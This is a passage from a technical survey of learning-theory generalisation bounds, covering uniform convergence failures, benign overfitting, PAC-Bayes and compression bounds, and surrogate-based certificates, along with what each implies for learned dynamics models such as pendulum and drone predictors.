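This removes the exponential dependence on dimension, but only for deterministic systems. Dong and colleagues prove that dependence on dimension returns when rewards are noisy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants set to one, the average loss per round falls below the maximum reward only after 100 million rounds. The version for dynamics models has a term of order $H^5$ under the square root. For episodes of 50 steps, this term multiplies the bound by about 50,000, even if all the smoothness constants equal one. A local optimum may also be a bad policy. For example, a drone at a local optimum could be hovering safely in the wrong place.

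### A bound for joint-embedding world models

Many current world models predict an encoding of the next observation rather than the observation itself. In a joint-embedding model, an encoder turns an observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor maps this list and the action to the encoding of the next observation. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that relates the training data to the quality of the plans.

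They show that a variant of the usual training objective amounts to compressing a large table. For each action, the table lists how often each observation occurs together with each possible next one, after normalisation. An encoding with $k$ numbers can keep the $k$ strongest patterns in the table, and the loss from discarding the rest is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, $\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$. They define planning regret as the probability of reaching the goal with the best plan minus the probability with the model's plan, so it is at most 1. For plans of $T$ steps in a deterministic system, the bound on this regret contains $2c_3T$ times a square root. The terms under the root are the singular values, the Rademacher complexities of the encoder and predictor multiplied by $c_1$, and a confidence term. The bound also includes a constant $c$. As in the simulation lemma,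 the errors are in probability, so they add up over the steps instead of multiplying.

The confidence term is the easiest to compute. It depends on the number of samples $n$, the encoding size $k$ and the largest size $\kappa$ of any number in the encoding. It is

$$\big(8k\kappa^2 + 2k^2\kappa^4\big)\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \delta\Big).$$

With $k = 10$, $\kappa = 1$ and plans of 25 steps, bringing the bound below 1 takes about ten trillion samples, assuming every other term is zero and $c_3$ is 1, its smallest possible value.

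The methods of the earlier sections can bound the Rademacher complexities, with the results described there. Nobody can compute the singular values for a real machine, because they belong to the true table of transition probabilities, which for camera images would have a row for every possible image. The factor $c_3$ is the square root of the largest ratio of one observation's probability as an outcome to another's probability as a starting point. It plays the role of the density ratio and is extremely large if some starting observations are extremely rare.

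The constant $c$ does not shrink with more data, and it can be large even in a simple case. Suppose there are finitely many states, all equally likely, that every action permutes them, and that the start and the goal are drawn independently. Then $c$ equals 2 minus the probability that a single action leads from the start to the goal. Since $c$ is at least 1, it alone makes the bound vacuous for any number of samples.

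Cui and colleagues do not evaluate the bound in their main experiments but use it to guide their design. The bound suggests that a larger encoding keeps more of the dynamics but takes more data to learn, so they combined features from several depths of the network instead of using only the last layer. On the block-pushing task, the best combination raised planning success over the last layer alone from 64 to 77 per cent at a horizon of 25, and from 7 to 14 per cent at a horizon of 75.

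## Is the fault in the calculations or in uniform convergence itself?

For the pendulum, the norm-based bound was thousands of times larger than the network's actual loss. The cause may be loose proofs and overly large hypothesis classes, which could be improved, or it may be uniform convergence itself. Theorists have proved that the usual form of uniform convergence cannot give useful bounds for some very large models that fit their training data perfectly. The pendulum networks are not of that kind, and for them loose proofs and overly large classes are the likelier explanation.

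### What random labels rule out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that deep networks can fit random labels. They therefore expect many real architectures to have a Rademacher complexity of about 1 when labels are $+1$ and $-1$. This is the highest possible value, so the resulting bound is trivial.

Training on random labels also gives a rough substitute for the exact complexity, which nobody can compute for a large network. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops a practical measure from this idea.

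Another approach is to study the training procedure instead of the hypothesis class. A procedure is uniformly stable if removing any one example from any dataset changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most a small amount $\beta$. Uniformly stable procedures generalise, and the proof holds even where uniform convergence fails. But Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability ignores the data and the labels. The condition must therefore hold for random labels too, and a procedure that fits those perfectly has a huge generalisation gap, so its $\beta$ cannot be small. This argument does not apply to weaker kinds of stability that depend on the data. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), though, the classical stability tools can also give vacuous bounds for models that fit their data exactly.

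The random-label experiment does not settle whether uniform convergence could give a non-vacuous bound for a much smaller class, such as the networks that training returns on real data. Norm-based bounds are an attempt to find such a class.

### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that explains generalisation should shrink with more data at about the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether norm-based bounds do this. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the MNIST digits and stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

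As the number $m$ of training images grew, the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as many images, the test error drops to about 37 per cent of its previous value and the bounds become almost five times as large.

These bounds grow with the training set size $m$ because the weight norms they depend on grow fast enough to outweigh the division by $\sqrt m$. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. Measuring that distance from a better reference point would not help much, because the distance between the weights learned from two independent datasets also grew with $m$. A parameter-counting bound may be enormous, but it shrinks as $m$ grows.

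This behaviour depends on the training settings. The networks were trained on one image at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. With squared loss, which is common for dynamics models, the distance from the starting weights still grew with $m$.

### A class of good classifiers with a useless bound

A large bound might only reflect a poor proof. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore construct a problem in which no uniform-convergence proof can give a small bound. They use the smallest class that uniform convergence could be applied to, which contains only the classifiers that training returns on typical datasets from the true distribution.

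Each input has a short signal part $x_1$ and a long noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, so it determines the label exactly. The noise part consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$ each, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier outputs $w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example, which adds up the inputs with their labels as signs:

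$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\, x_{2,i} .$$

The weights on the noise part are therefore the sum of the noise in the training examples. Multiplying the output by the correct label gives a positive number when the answer is correct.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{m/D}$ | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
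| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | about $-32$ | about $-28$ |

With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the standard deviation is about 1. The classifier then misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new examples and none of the training examples. But it misclassifies every example in the reversed dataset, which is exactly as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

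A uniform bound may fail on a set of datasets with probability $\delta$, but this set must be the same for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most one quarter, a random dataset and its reversal both lie outside the set with probability at least one half. So some classifier in the class has an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on a dataset that the bound must cover. Any two-sided uniform bound must be at least as large as the gap between these errors, which is almost 1.

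The standard norm-based bound is vacuous here for every $m$. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36. The $\sqrt m$ cancels in the complexity, so the complexity divided by the margin is $6 \times 5.7/36 \approx 0.94$. Symmetrisation doubles this to 1.9, which is above the trivial bound of 1.

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. The theorem covers only specially constructed distributions. Every classifier in its class has a tiny expected error, so removing bad models cannot fix the bound.

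Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate the classes using $m$ examples, with $m$ between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell like $1/\sqrt m$. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting dataset is as likely as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. The decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere, but new points almost never land in a bulge. They conjecture that training usually finds a fit that is simple overall but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data.

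### The failure runs in the harmless direction

In these examples a good classifier performs badly on an unlucky dataset, whereas an engineer worries about a bad model that performs well in training. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a guarantee of good performance only has to exclude the second case. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and expected loss in both directions.

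However, the standard proofs do not separate the two directions. In symmetrisation, swapping a sample with its ghost only flips a sign, so the same Rademacher complexity bounds both $L - \hat L$ and $\hat L - L$. The Rademacher bounds in the earlier sections are therefore large if either gap is large, even though they are stated for only one direction. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation.

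Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that a purely one-sided bound exists whenever training generalises, but only in a circular way. If the class is restricted to predictors with a small expected loss, the bound holds by definition. Showing that the trained predictor belongs to this class requires already knowing that it generalises.

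### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep uniform convergence but apply it to a surrogate $g$, a predictor close to the trained one $\hat f$. The gap splits into three parts:

$$L(\hat f) - \hat L(\hat f) = \big[L(\hat f) - L(g)\big] + \big[L(g) - \hat L(g)\big] + \big[\hat L(g) - \hat L(\hat f)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. A good surrogate fits the training data less closely than $\hat f$ but belongs to a class with a small generalisation gap.

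Their main example is linear regression with more features than samples, where the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Many weight vectors then interpolate the data, fitting every label exactly, noise included. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator. Bartlett, Long and two co-authors had shown in 2019 that its expected squared loss on new data can approach $\sigma^2$, the lowest value any predictor can reach, even though it fits the noise. This benign overfitting requires many more low-variance directions in the data than there are samples, so that the fitted noise is spread thinly across them and hardly affects new predictions.

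This interpolator has zero training loss, so its gap is about $\sigma^2$. Negrea and colleagues prove that no class containing it with probability above two thirds can have a two-sided bound of $1.5\sigma^2$ or less as the data grow. Their surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody could compute it from real data, but the proof only requires that it exist. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the gap for the surrogate's class shrinks as the data grow. The surrogate's training loss is the average squared noise, about $\sigma^2$, and its expected loss differs from that of the real predictor by a vanishing amount. The three parts of the gap therefore add up to the correct $\sigma^2$.

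In their other example the labels contain no noise, so they build the surrogate by discarding part of the data instead. The inputs are random strings of 40 bits, and the label records whether at most half of the bits are ones. The classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 1,000 training examples, that is fewer than one string in a billion. But the dataset made of these flipped strings is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the classifier gets practically all of it wrong. The surrogate averages over the classifiers produced by redrawing the first 20 bits of every training string and retraining. This gives a bound of about 0.7 per cent on the original classifier's generalisation gap.

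The method still requires a proof that the surrogate behaves like the trained model. For the regression example, this took a detailed analysis of the features' covariance. Averaging over redrawn data makes the two expected losses equal automatically, but one must then work out the surrogate's training loss. Neither example suggests a surrogate for a deep dynamics model.

### Counting only predictors that fit exactly

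Zhou and colleagues study a similar regression problem, with a few real features and very many weak junk features unrelated to the labels. The minimum-norm interpolator fits most of the noise with the junk features, and its expected loss again approaches $\sigma^2$. But among all predictors whose weight norm is no larger than the interpolator's, the largest two-sided gap between training and expected loss goes to infinity.

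Choosing a better function class does not help. Reversing the sign of all junk features gives an equally likely dataset. In the simplest case, there are no real features and the labels $Y$ are pure noise. A predictor trained on the reversed data outputs $-Y$ on the original inputs, so its average squared error on the original data is $4\sigma^2$, while its expected loss is $\sigma^2$. Any two-sided bound for this problem must therefore be at least $3\sigma^2$, although the true generalisation gap is $\sigma^2$.

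They then require uniform convergence only for predictors that have zero training loss as well as limited length. This excludes predictors with low expected loss but high training loss. The restriction has long been standard in learning theory for data without noise, and it makes the bound exact. If $\alpha$ is at least 1, the worst interpolator that is at most $\alpha$ times as long as the shortest has an expected loss of $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ in the limit. An interpolator 10 per cent longer than the shortest therefore has an expected loss of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit. This guarantee requires both a short weight vector and a perfect fit.

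Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every interpolator of length at most $B$ satisfies

$$L(w) \;\le\; (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}{n},$$

provided $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector $w^\ast$. The fraction is the square of the complexity $\mu b/\sqrt n$ of linear predictors, and $\gamma$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. In the benign case the shortest interpolator has a length of at most about $\lVert w^\ast\rVert + \sigma\sqrt{n/\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}$. Putting this in for $B$ gives

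$$L(\hat w) \;\lesssim\; \Big(\sigma + \lVert w^\ast\rVert\sqrt{\tfrac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}{n}}\Big)^2 ,$$

which approaches $\sigma^2$ when the second term vanishes. A norm-based uniform bound can thus explain benign overfitting completely, at least for a linear model. The constant has to be right, though. An earlier general theorem had the same form, but with a constant of up to 200,000 and a factor of $\ln^3 n$.

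Koehler and colleagues' proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs and includes a constant for which they give only an upper bound of 66. If the constant is 66, their general theorem applies at 95 per cent confidence only with at least about 13,000 independent samples.

### The same predictor from two different problems

Many norm-based bounds depend only on the trained predictor, the number of samples $n$ and the confidence level. Bartlett and Long prove that any such bound must sometimes be far too large for the minimum-norm interpolator, provided the bound holds for all distributions of a fixed scale and does not get much worse with more data. In some ordinary Gaussian problems, the interpolator's loss is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant for most values of $n$.

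The proof compares a continuous problem with a repeating one. In the continuous problem, the inputs are Gaussian, no input occurs twice, and overfitting is benign. The repeating problem has only $2n$ possible inputs, and about $1.39n$ draws from them produce $n$ distinct inputs on average. The minimum-norm interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each, so with suitable noise in the continuous problem, both problems produce predictors with exactly the same distribution.

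Memorising is harmful in the repeating problem because inputs recur. About 35 per cent of the possible inputs appear exactly once in the data. On these the predictor returns one noisy label, so when the input recurs with fresh noise, the squared error averages $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. A valid formula must therefore be large for the repeating problem. The continuous problem produces the same predictors, so the formula is large there too.

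Koehler and colleagues reply that this argument does not cover formulas that use the training loss. In the repeating problem, some inputs occur several times with different labels, so no predictor can fit them all and the training loss is not zero. The data are therefore enough to tell the two problems apart.

### No formula is tight for every system

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, when the model class is large, letting the formula use the training data as well as the trained model is still not enough. Their theorem covers every way of computing an estimate from the data and the model, whether or not it uses uniform convergence.

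A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce every labelling of some $d$ inputs. Suppose the true labelling of these inputs is chosen at random and the sample contains at most $d/2$ of them. One learner happens to return the true function, and another returns a random function that agrees with the sample. The sample and the returned function together have the same distribution in both cases. But the first learner's error is zero, while the second gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, for an error of about one quarter or more. Any estimate of the error from the sample and the returned function is therefore off by about 1/8 or more for one of the learners, with probability about one half.

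Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns part of a rich class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate on every distribution, even if the estimate uses full knowledge of the training algorithm. Their example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of $d$ bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an algorithm favours certain parities, it returns one of them whenever it fits the data. With fewer than $d$ examples, a favoured parity can fit by accident, so the algorithm's error is either 0 or one half, and every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.14. For a similar problem with 11 labels, every estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

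The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues don't apply to estimates from held-out data, because those estimates use information beyond the training set. A bound can also be tight if it explicitly assumes something about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues urge theorists to state such assumptions. They concede that opinions differ on how many published bounds their theorems affect.

In 2024 they studied which algorithms allow accurate estimates. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) studies the same question for any event that depends on the data. When the event is an error by the trained classifier, the paper's notion of accurate estimation matches theirs except in how accuracy is measured. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) derives a new bound for networks that minimise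 the training loss, which improves on VC bounds when the dataset is not much larger than the network. The impossibility theorem still applies to any such bound that uses no information about the distribution.

### What carries over to dynamics models

Predicting a next state is regression, which has no margin, but Nagarajan and Kolter's construction still works with a small change. Suppose the next value of some variable is either $+1$ or $-1$, and predictions are clipped to the range from $-1$ to $1$, as Stamouli and colleagues clip theirs. The outputs 4 and 36 become 1, which is correct, and $-28$ becomes $-1$, which is wrong. The loss on the reversed dataset is then 2, the largest possible, while the expected loss is close to zero. Two-sided uniform convergence can therefore fail completely for a learned dynamics model. But the system in this example is bizarre, since its next state depends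 on a faint signal among thousands of irrelevant coordinates.

For least squares without clipping, the proved failure is much milder. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower limit of three times the noise variance. If the noise variance is 0.01, that limit is 0.03, which would be a useful bound on the squared error for the pendulum, where the squared loss can reach 64. The theorem therefore does not explain bounds that are thousands of times too large.

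The impossibility theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also applies if the networks can send each of $d$ states to either of two next values, a distance $c$ apart, in every combination. The loss is then $c$ times the error rate, and any estimate of it is off by about $c/8$. Physics usually limits $c$. With six inputs scaled to the unit range and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a million states spaced 0.1 apart can have next values that differ by 0.1 in every combination. With fewer than 500,000 samples, no formula based on the data and the network can then estimate the loss to better than about 0.012 for all such systems. That is accurate enough for many purposes, so the theorem matters much less when the dynamics are known to be smooth.

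Large models can also memorise noisy transitions. A network with ten million weights trained on 100,000 steps of flight could fit every gust in the recording, and it is doubtful that this would be benign. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with $n$ samples and $p$ Gaussian features, even the best possible interpolator has an expected loss of about $\sigma^2 p/(p-n)$. Coming within 10 per cent of the noise level therefore takes 11 times as many features as samples, or 1.1 million for this recording. A wide network can compute that many features, but it computes them all from the drone's 22 inputs, which lie on a 16-dimensional surface. A hovering drone also keeps returning to nearly the same states, where a memorised gust would distort the prediction each time. This is more like Bartlett and Long's repeating problem than their continuous one.

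The theorems on benign overfitting described so far also assume independent samples. *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Models with Over-Parameterization* (2022) addresses dependent data, but only for linear models. A linear model of the drone could interpolate at most 22 noisy transitions, about one second of flight at 20 steps a second, so benign overfitting matters mainly for linear models with a very large number of features. For a deep network that learns its features from one noisy trajectory, benign overfitting is at best plausible.

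These failure theorems do not cover the pendulum networks, which have fewer weights than recorded target values and are trained on data with no noise to memorise. Repeating Nagarajan and Kolter's argument would require an equally likely recording on which a good network fails. Reversing the sign of every angle and velocity gives an equally likely recording if the starting states are symmetric, but a network with 65 hidden units that predicts well on average is unlikely to fail on exactly those states. A small uniform bound may well exist for the networks that training returns on the pendulum, although nobody has derived one.

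Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The drone network of Shi and colleagues goes further, because its spectral normalisation fixes the product of the spectral norms, so the product cannot grow with the data as it did on MNIST.

*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves an error bound for regression with a penalty on a norm of the network's weights. The bound holds for noisy targets and networks of any width above a threshold, and its main term shrinks as data accumulate. However, it requires a minimum penalty strength, and for a network with $L$ layers and $d$ inputs, both that minimum and the bound contain a factor that grows like $2^L\sqrt d$.

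## Can a bound on the particular trained network do better?

Bounds on the particular trained network do better for image classifiers. Since 2017 theorists have computed error bounds well below the trivial 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples, and on one dataset of small photographs the best bounds are now within about eight percentage points of the test error. These bounds are tighter the more strongly a preference fixed before training favoured the trained network, and they don't require every network in the class to generalise well. Most of them apply to a modified copy of the trained network, and hardly anyone has computed one for a learned dynamics model.

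### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Choose a probability distribution $P$ over networks before anyone looks at the recording. Theorists call it the prior. After training, choose any other distribution $Q$, the posterior, which might be a cloud of small random changes around the trained weights. For a loss between 0 and $C$ and $n$ independent samples, the theorem, in the form given in *Bound to Disagree*, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

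$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\,L(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\,\hat L(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The left side is the average expected loss of networks drawn from $Q$. The first term on the right is the average training loss of the same networks, which we can estimate by sampling from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}$, is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks that are unlikely under $P$. It replaces the union bound's $\ln M$. The last logarithm accounts for the confidence level and is about 6 for the pendulum's 150 trajectories.

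The proof is short. Write $g$ for the generalisation gap of a network fixed in advance. Averaged over datasets, $\exp(2ng^2/C^2)$ is at most $2\sqrt n$, a result closely related to Hoeffding's inequality. Since $P$ does not depend on the data, the same limit holds for networks drawn from $P$, and their average exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ on at most a share $\delta$ of datasets. A standard inequality, the change of measure, then moves from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $\varphi$ of the network,

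$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,\varphi \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\, e^{\varphi}.$$

Setting $\varphi = 2ng^2/C^2$ and taking a square root gives the theorem. Training enters only in this last step, so $Q$ may depend on the data in any way.

For a network with normally distributed weights, the divergence is a sum over weights. Suppose the prior gives a weight a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior centres it one unit away with standard deviation $s$. The weight then adds $s^2/2 + \ln(1/s)$ to the divergence. This is 0.5 if the weight can keep its full spread and 6.9 if it must be right to a thousandth, so the divergence is larger when training had to set the weights more precisely. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them, and such solutions have a small divergence.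 On the pendulum, the penalty stays below the ceiling of 8 only if the 860 weights add less than about 294 in total, or 0.34 each on average, so most of them would have to stay near where the prior put them.

### Counting bits instead of weights

If $Q$ consists of a single network $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. Any code for writing networks down supplies a prior for this case, because a network that the code describes in $b$ bits can get a probability of about $2^{-b}$. The charge is then $b\ln 2$, or about $0.69\,b$, where a parameter count would charge for every weight the network has. Wilson derives the bound from the union bound with unequal shares of $\delta$:

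$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L(h) + C\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

(In practice $2\ln b$ is added under the root, to pay for marking where the description ends.)

For a network described in 1,000 bits, with 10,000 independent samples and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the numerator at 95 per cent confidence is $693 + 3 = 696$. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root bounds the gap at about 0.19. A thousand bits can hold only 31 weights at 32 bits each, so a network of ordinary size has to be compressed very heavily to get a bound this small.

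Dziugaite and Roy use a form of the theorem that is sharper when the training loss is small. If the training loss is zero, it bounds the expected loss by $1-e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the sum of the divergence and $\ln(n/\delta)$, divided by $n-1$. In the example the bound is about 0.07. The fast rates for least squares needed the class to contain the true function or something close to it, but here a low training loss is enough.

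The penalty also separates real data from random labels. Most lists of 10,000 random yes-or-no labels have no description much shorter than 10,000 bits, so a network that reproduces such a list cannot have one either. Its penalty is therefore at least about 0.59, and the guarantee is correct because the network's error on new data is 0.5. A network of the same shape that learned a real regularity may compress to far fewer bits and have a much smaller penalty.

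### What the first computed bounds covered

Dziugaite and Roy started from the weights that gradient descent had found for a two-class version of MNIST. They then ran gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting the centre and spread of a distribution over each weight. With tens of thousands of images and networks of up to millions of weights, the bounds on the error rate were between 16 and 22 per cent. Held-out images gave bounds of about 3 per cent. The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to a network that draws new random weights from these distributions for each prediction, not to the original network with fixed weights.

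In 2019 Wenda Zhou and four co-authors used compression to bound the error of an MNIST network at about 46 per cent, according to the comparison in Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Escaping Parameter Space*. The network's test error was about 1 per cent. They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million photographs. By 2022 Lotfi and co-authors had lowered the MNIST bound to 11.6 per cent by training inside a small subspace of the weights and rounding the result coarsely. Their bound on the CIFAR-10 photographs was about 58 per cent, compared with an error of 90 per cent for random guessing.

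In 2024 Lotfi's group extended the method to language models with billions of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) points out that the bound covers a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with weights rounded to 2 bits, not the model Meta released. All of these methods need only the training data, but each guarantee applies to a noisy or compressed version of the network.

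Some of the remaining looseness comes from describing networks by their weights. The rescaling of ReLU weights that made the norm-based penalties unreliable can also make the divergence arbitrarily large. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the rescaling of prior and posterior that minimises the divergence. Changing the prior after seeing the data would normally invalidate the theorem, but it is allowed here because the theorem also holds with a divergence that ignores rescaling and is never larger than the one they compute. In their experiments, the divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, making some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The result still covers networks with random weights and uses no extra data.

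### Wilson's argument

Wilson uses the description-length bound to explain why large networks generalise. Wilson argues that a model should be able to express nearly anything but have a mild preference for simple functions, a "soft inductive bias", whereas classical theory limits what the model can express. The bound then depends on the training loss and the compressed size of the trained function, not on what else the class contains, so a class's ability to fit pure noise does not loosen it. Wilson concludes that harmless overfitting and the success of oversized networks are neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks, and that PAC-Bayes theory already accounted for them.

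One computes the bound by training the network with any method, measuring its training loss and the size of its stored file, and substituting both into the formula. The result is vacuous for an uncompressed network. Ten million weights at 32 bits make a file of 320 million bits, and with a million independent samples the penalty is about ten times the largest possible loss. A useful bound therefore requires networks that compress by a factor of many thousands while still predicting well. The results above show that this is possible for image classifiers, with some loss of accuracy.

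Why training should find such functions is a separate question. Wilson suggests that adding parameters strengthens the preference for simple solutions. The preference also has to suit the problem, since Gastpar and colleagues proved that no formula is tight for every distribution. A preference for short descriptions seems likely to suit machines that obey smooth equations with a few constants. But a deep network's weights are an inefficient way to write such equations down, and the bound depends on the length of the description actually used.

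### Covering the network that was actually trained

*Bound to Disagree* gets from the compressed relative back to the original by measuring how often the two differ. Let $f$ be the original network and $h$ a surrogate with a good bound of its own. An image that $f$ gets wrong is either one that $h$ also gets wrong or one on which they disagree, so

$$L(f) \le L(h) + \Pr[f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}].$$

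Estimating the second term takes inputs that neither network trained on, but no labels.

For an MNIST network with a test error of 0.5 per cent, a surrogate whose description took about 40 bytes gave a bound of 3.45 per cent. The description was that short because a network trained on a fifth of the data served as the prior, so only the later adjustments to it counted towards the length. A norm-based bound for the same MNIST network was about three million times the maximum possible error. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8 per cent, a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35 per cent and a surrogate with noisy weights gave 28 per cent.

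The simplest surrogate, a second network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, gave the best bounds in both cases, 1.8 per cent on MNIST and 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. Because the test images played no part in training the surrogate, this bound has no complexity term. It is a held-out test of the surrogate plus a comparison between the two networks. The noisy-weight surrogates also came close to a held-out test. After pretraining on part of the data, their divergence from the prior was only about 1 to 5, so the remaining data did little more than test the pretrained network.

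Göring and colleagues also certify the original network. They split the training data into five parts, or folds, and train an extra network on each set of four. The bound adds up three quantities:

1. the error, on the part left out, of a rule that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer;
2. how often that rule disagrees with the extra network;
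3. how often the extra network disagrees with the original, measured on separate unlabelled images.

For the standard image network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. Allowing for chance raises their total to 12.4 per cent, compared with a test error of 4.3 per cent.

Replacing the first two terms with the extra network's own error on the part left out would be simpler and give a smaller bound, since the extra network can only err where the neighbour rule errs or the two disagree. Göring and colleagues use the neighbour rule for diagnosis. When they added a training penalty that pushed images of the same class apart inside the network, the network still fitted the training data perfectly, but its test accuracy and the neighbour rule's both fell towards chance.

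| Bound | What it covers | Data beyond the training set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | network with random weights | none | about 17% (two classes) | – |
| Zhou and co-authors, 2019 | compressed network | none | about 46% | – |
| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | compressed network | none | 11.6% | about 58% |
| *Bound to Disagree*, best surrogate | original network | unlabelled inputs | 1.8% | 17.4% |
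| Göring and colleagues | original network | unlabelled inputs | 2.6% | 12.4% |

Than and Phan bound the error of the original network using a partition of the input space. *Bound to Disagree* evaluated their method and obtained bounds of 87 per cent on MNIST and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10, about the error rate of random guessing.

For a dynamics model, the step from surrogate to original is even simpler. If the loss is the distance between predicted and true next state, the triangle inequality bounds the original's loss by the surrogate's loss plus the distance between their predictions. But using unlabelled data no longer saves the money it does with photographs, which are cheap to collect and expensive to label. The label of a recorded state is the next state, which the sensors record anyway. An engineer with fresh states therefore nearly always has fresh transitions too, and can test the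 original model on them directly. The method of Göring and colleagues applies only to classification, and they leave regression to future work.

### Stability and mutual information

Two other families of bounds also concern the training procedure instead of the class. Uniform stability, which limits the effect of any one training example, is open to the random-label objection. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, make the same objection in general terms, that the definition covers every possible value of the data, however unlikely. The third term of Göring and colleagues avoids this by measuring stability on the data at hand, counting the predictions that change when a fifth of the examples are removed.

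Mutual information measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. For a loss between 0 and $C$, the expected generalisation gap is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{I(\text{weights};\,\text{data})}{2n}} .$$

This resembles the PAC-Bayes bound because the mutual information is the divergence of the posterior from the best possible prior, averaged over datasets. But it depends on the unknown data distribution, and it is infinite when a deterministic procedure returns real-valued weights that determine the data. The guarantee also holds only on average over datasets, not for the one recording an engineer has. One refinement draws $2n$ samples, trains on a random half and measures how easily that half can be identified from the weights. It tends to give non-vacuous values for networks, although *Bound to Disagree* notes that it needs extra labelled data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues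 give an example in which uniform stability shows that a procedure generalises but most existing information-based bounds do not.

### What changes for a dynamics model

The networks in the table classify independent images, with a loss of 0 or 1. A dynamics model differs in both respects.

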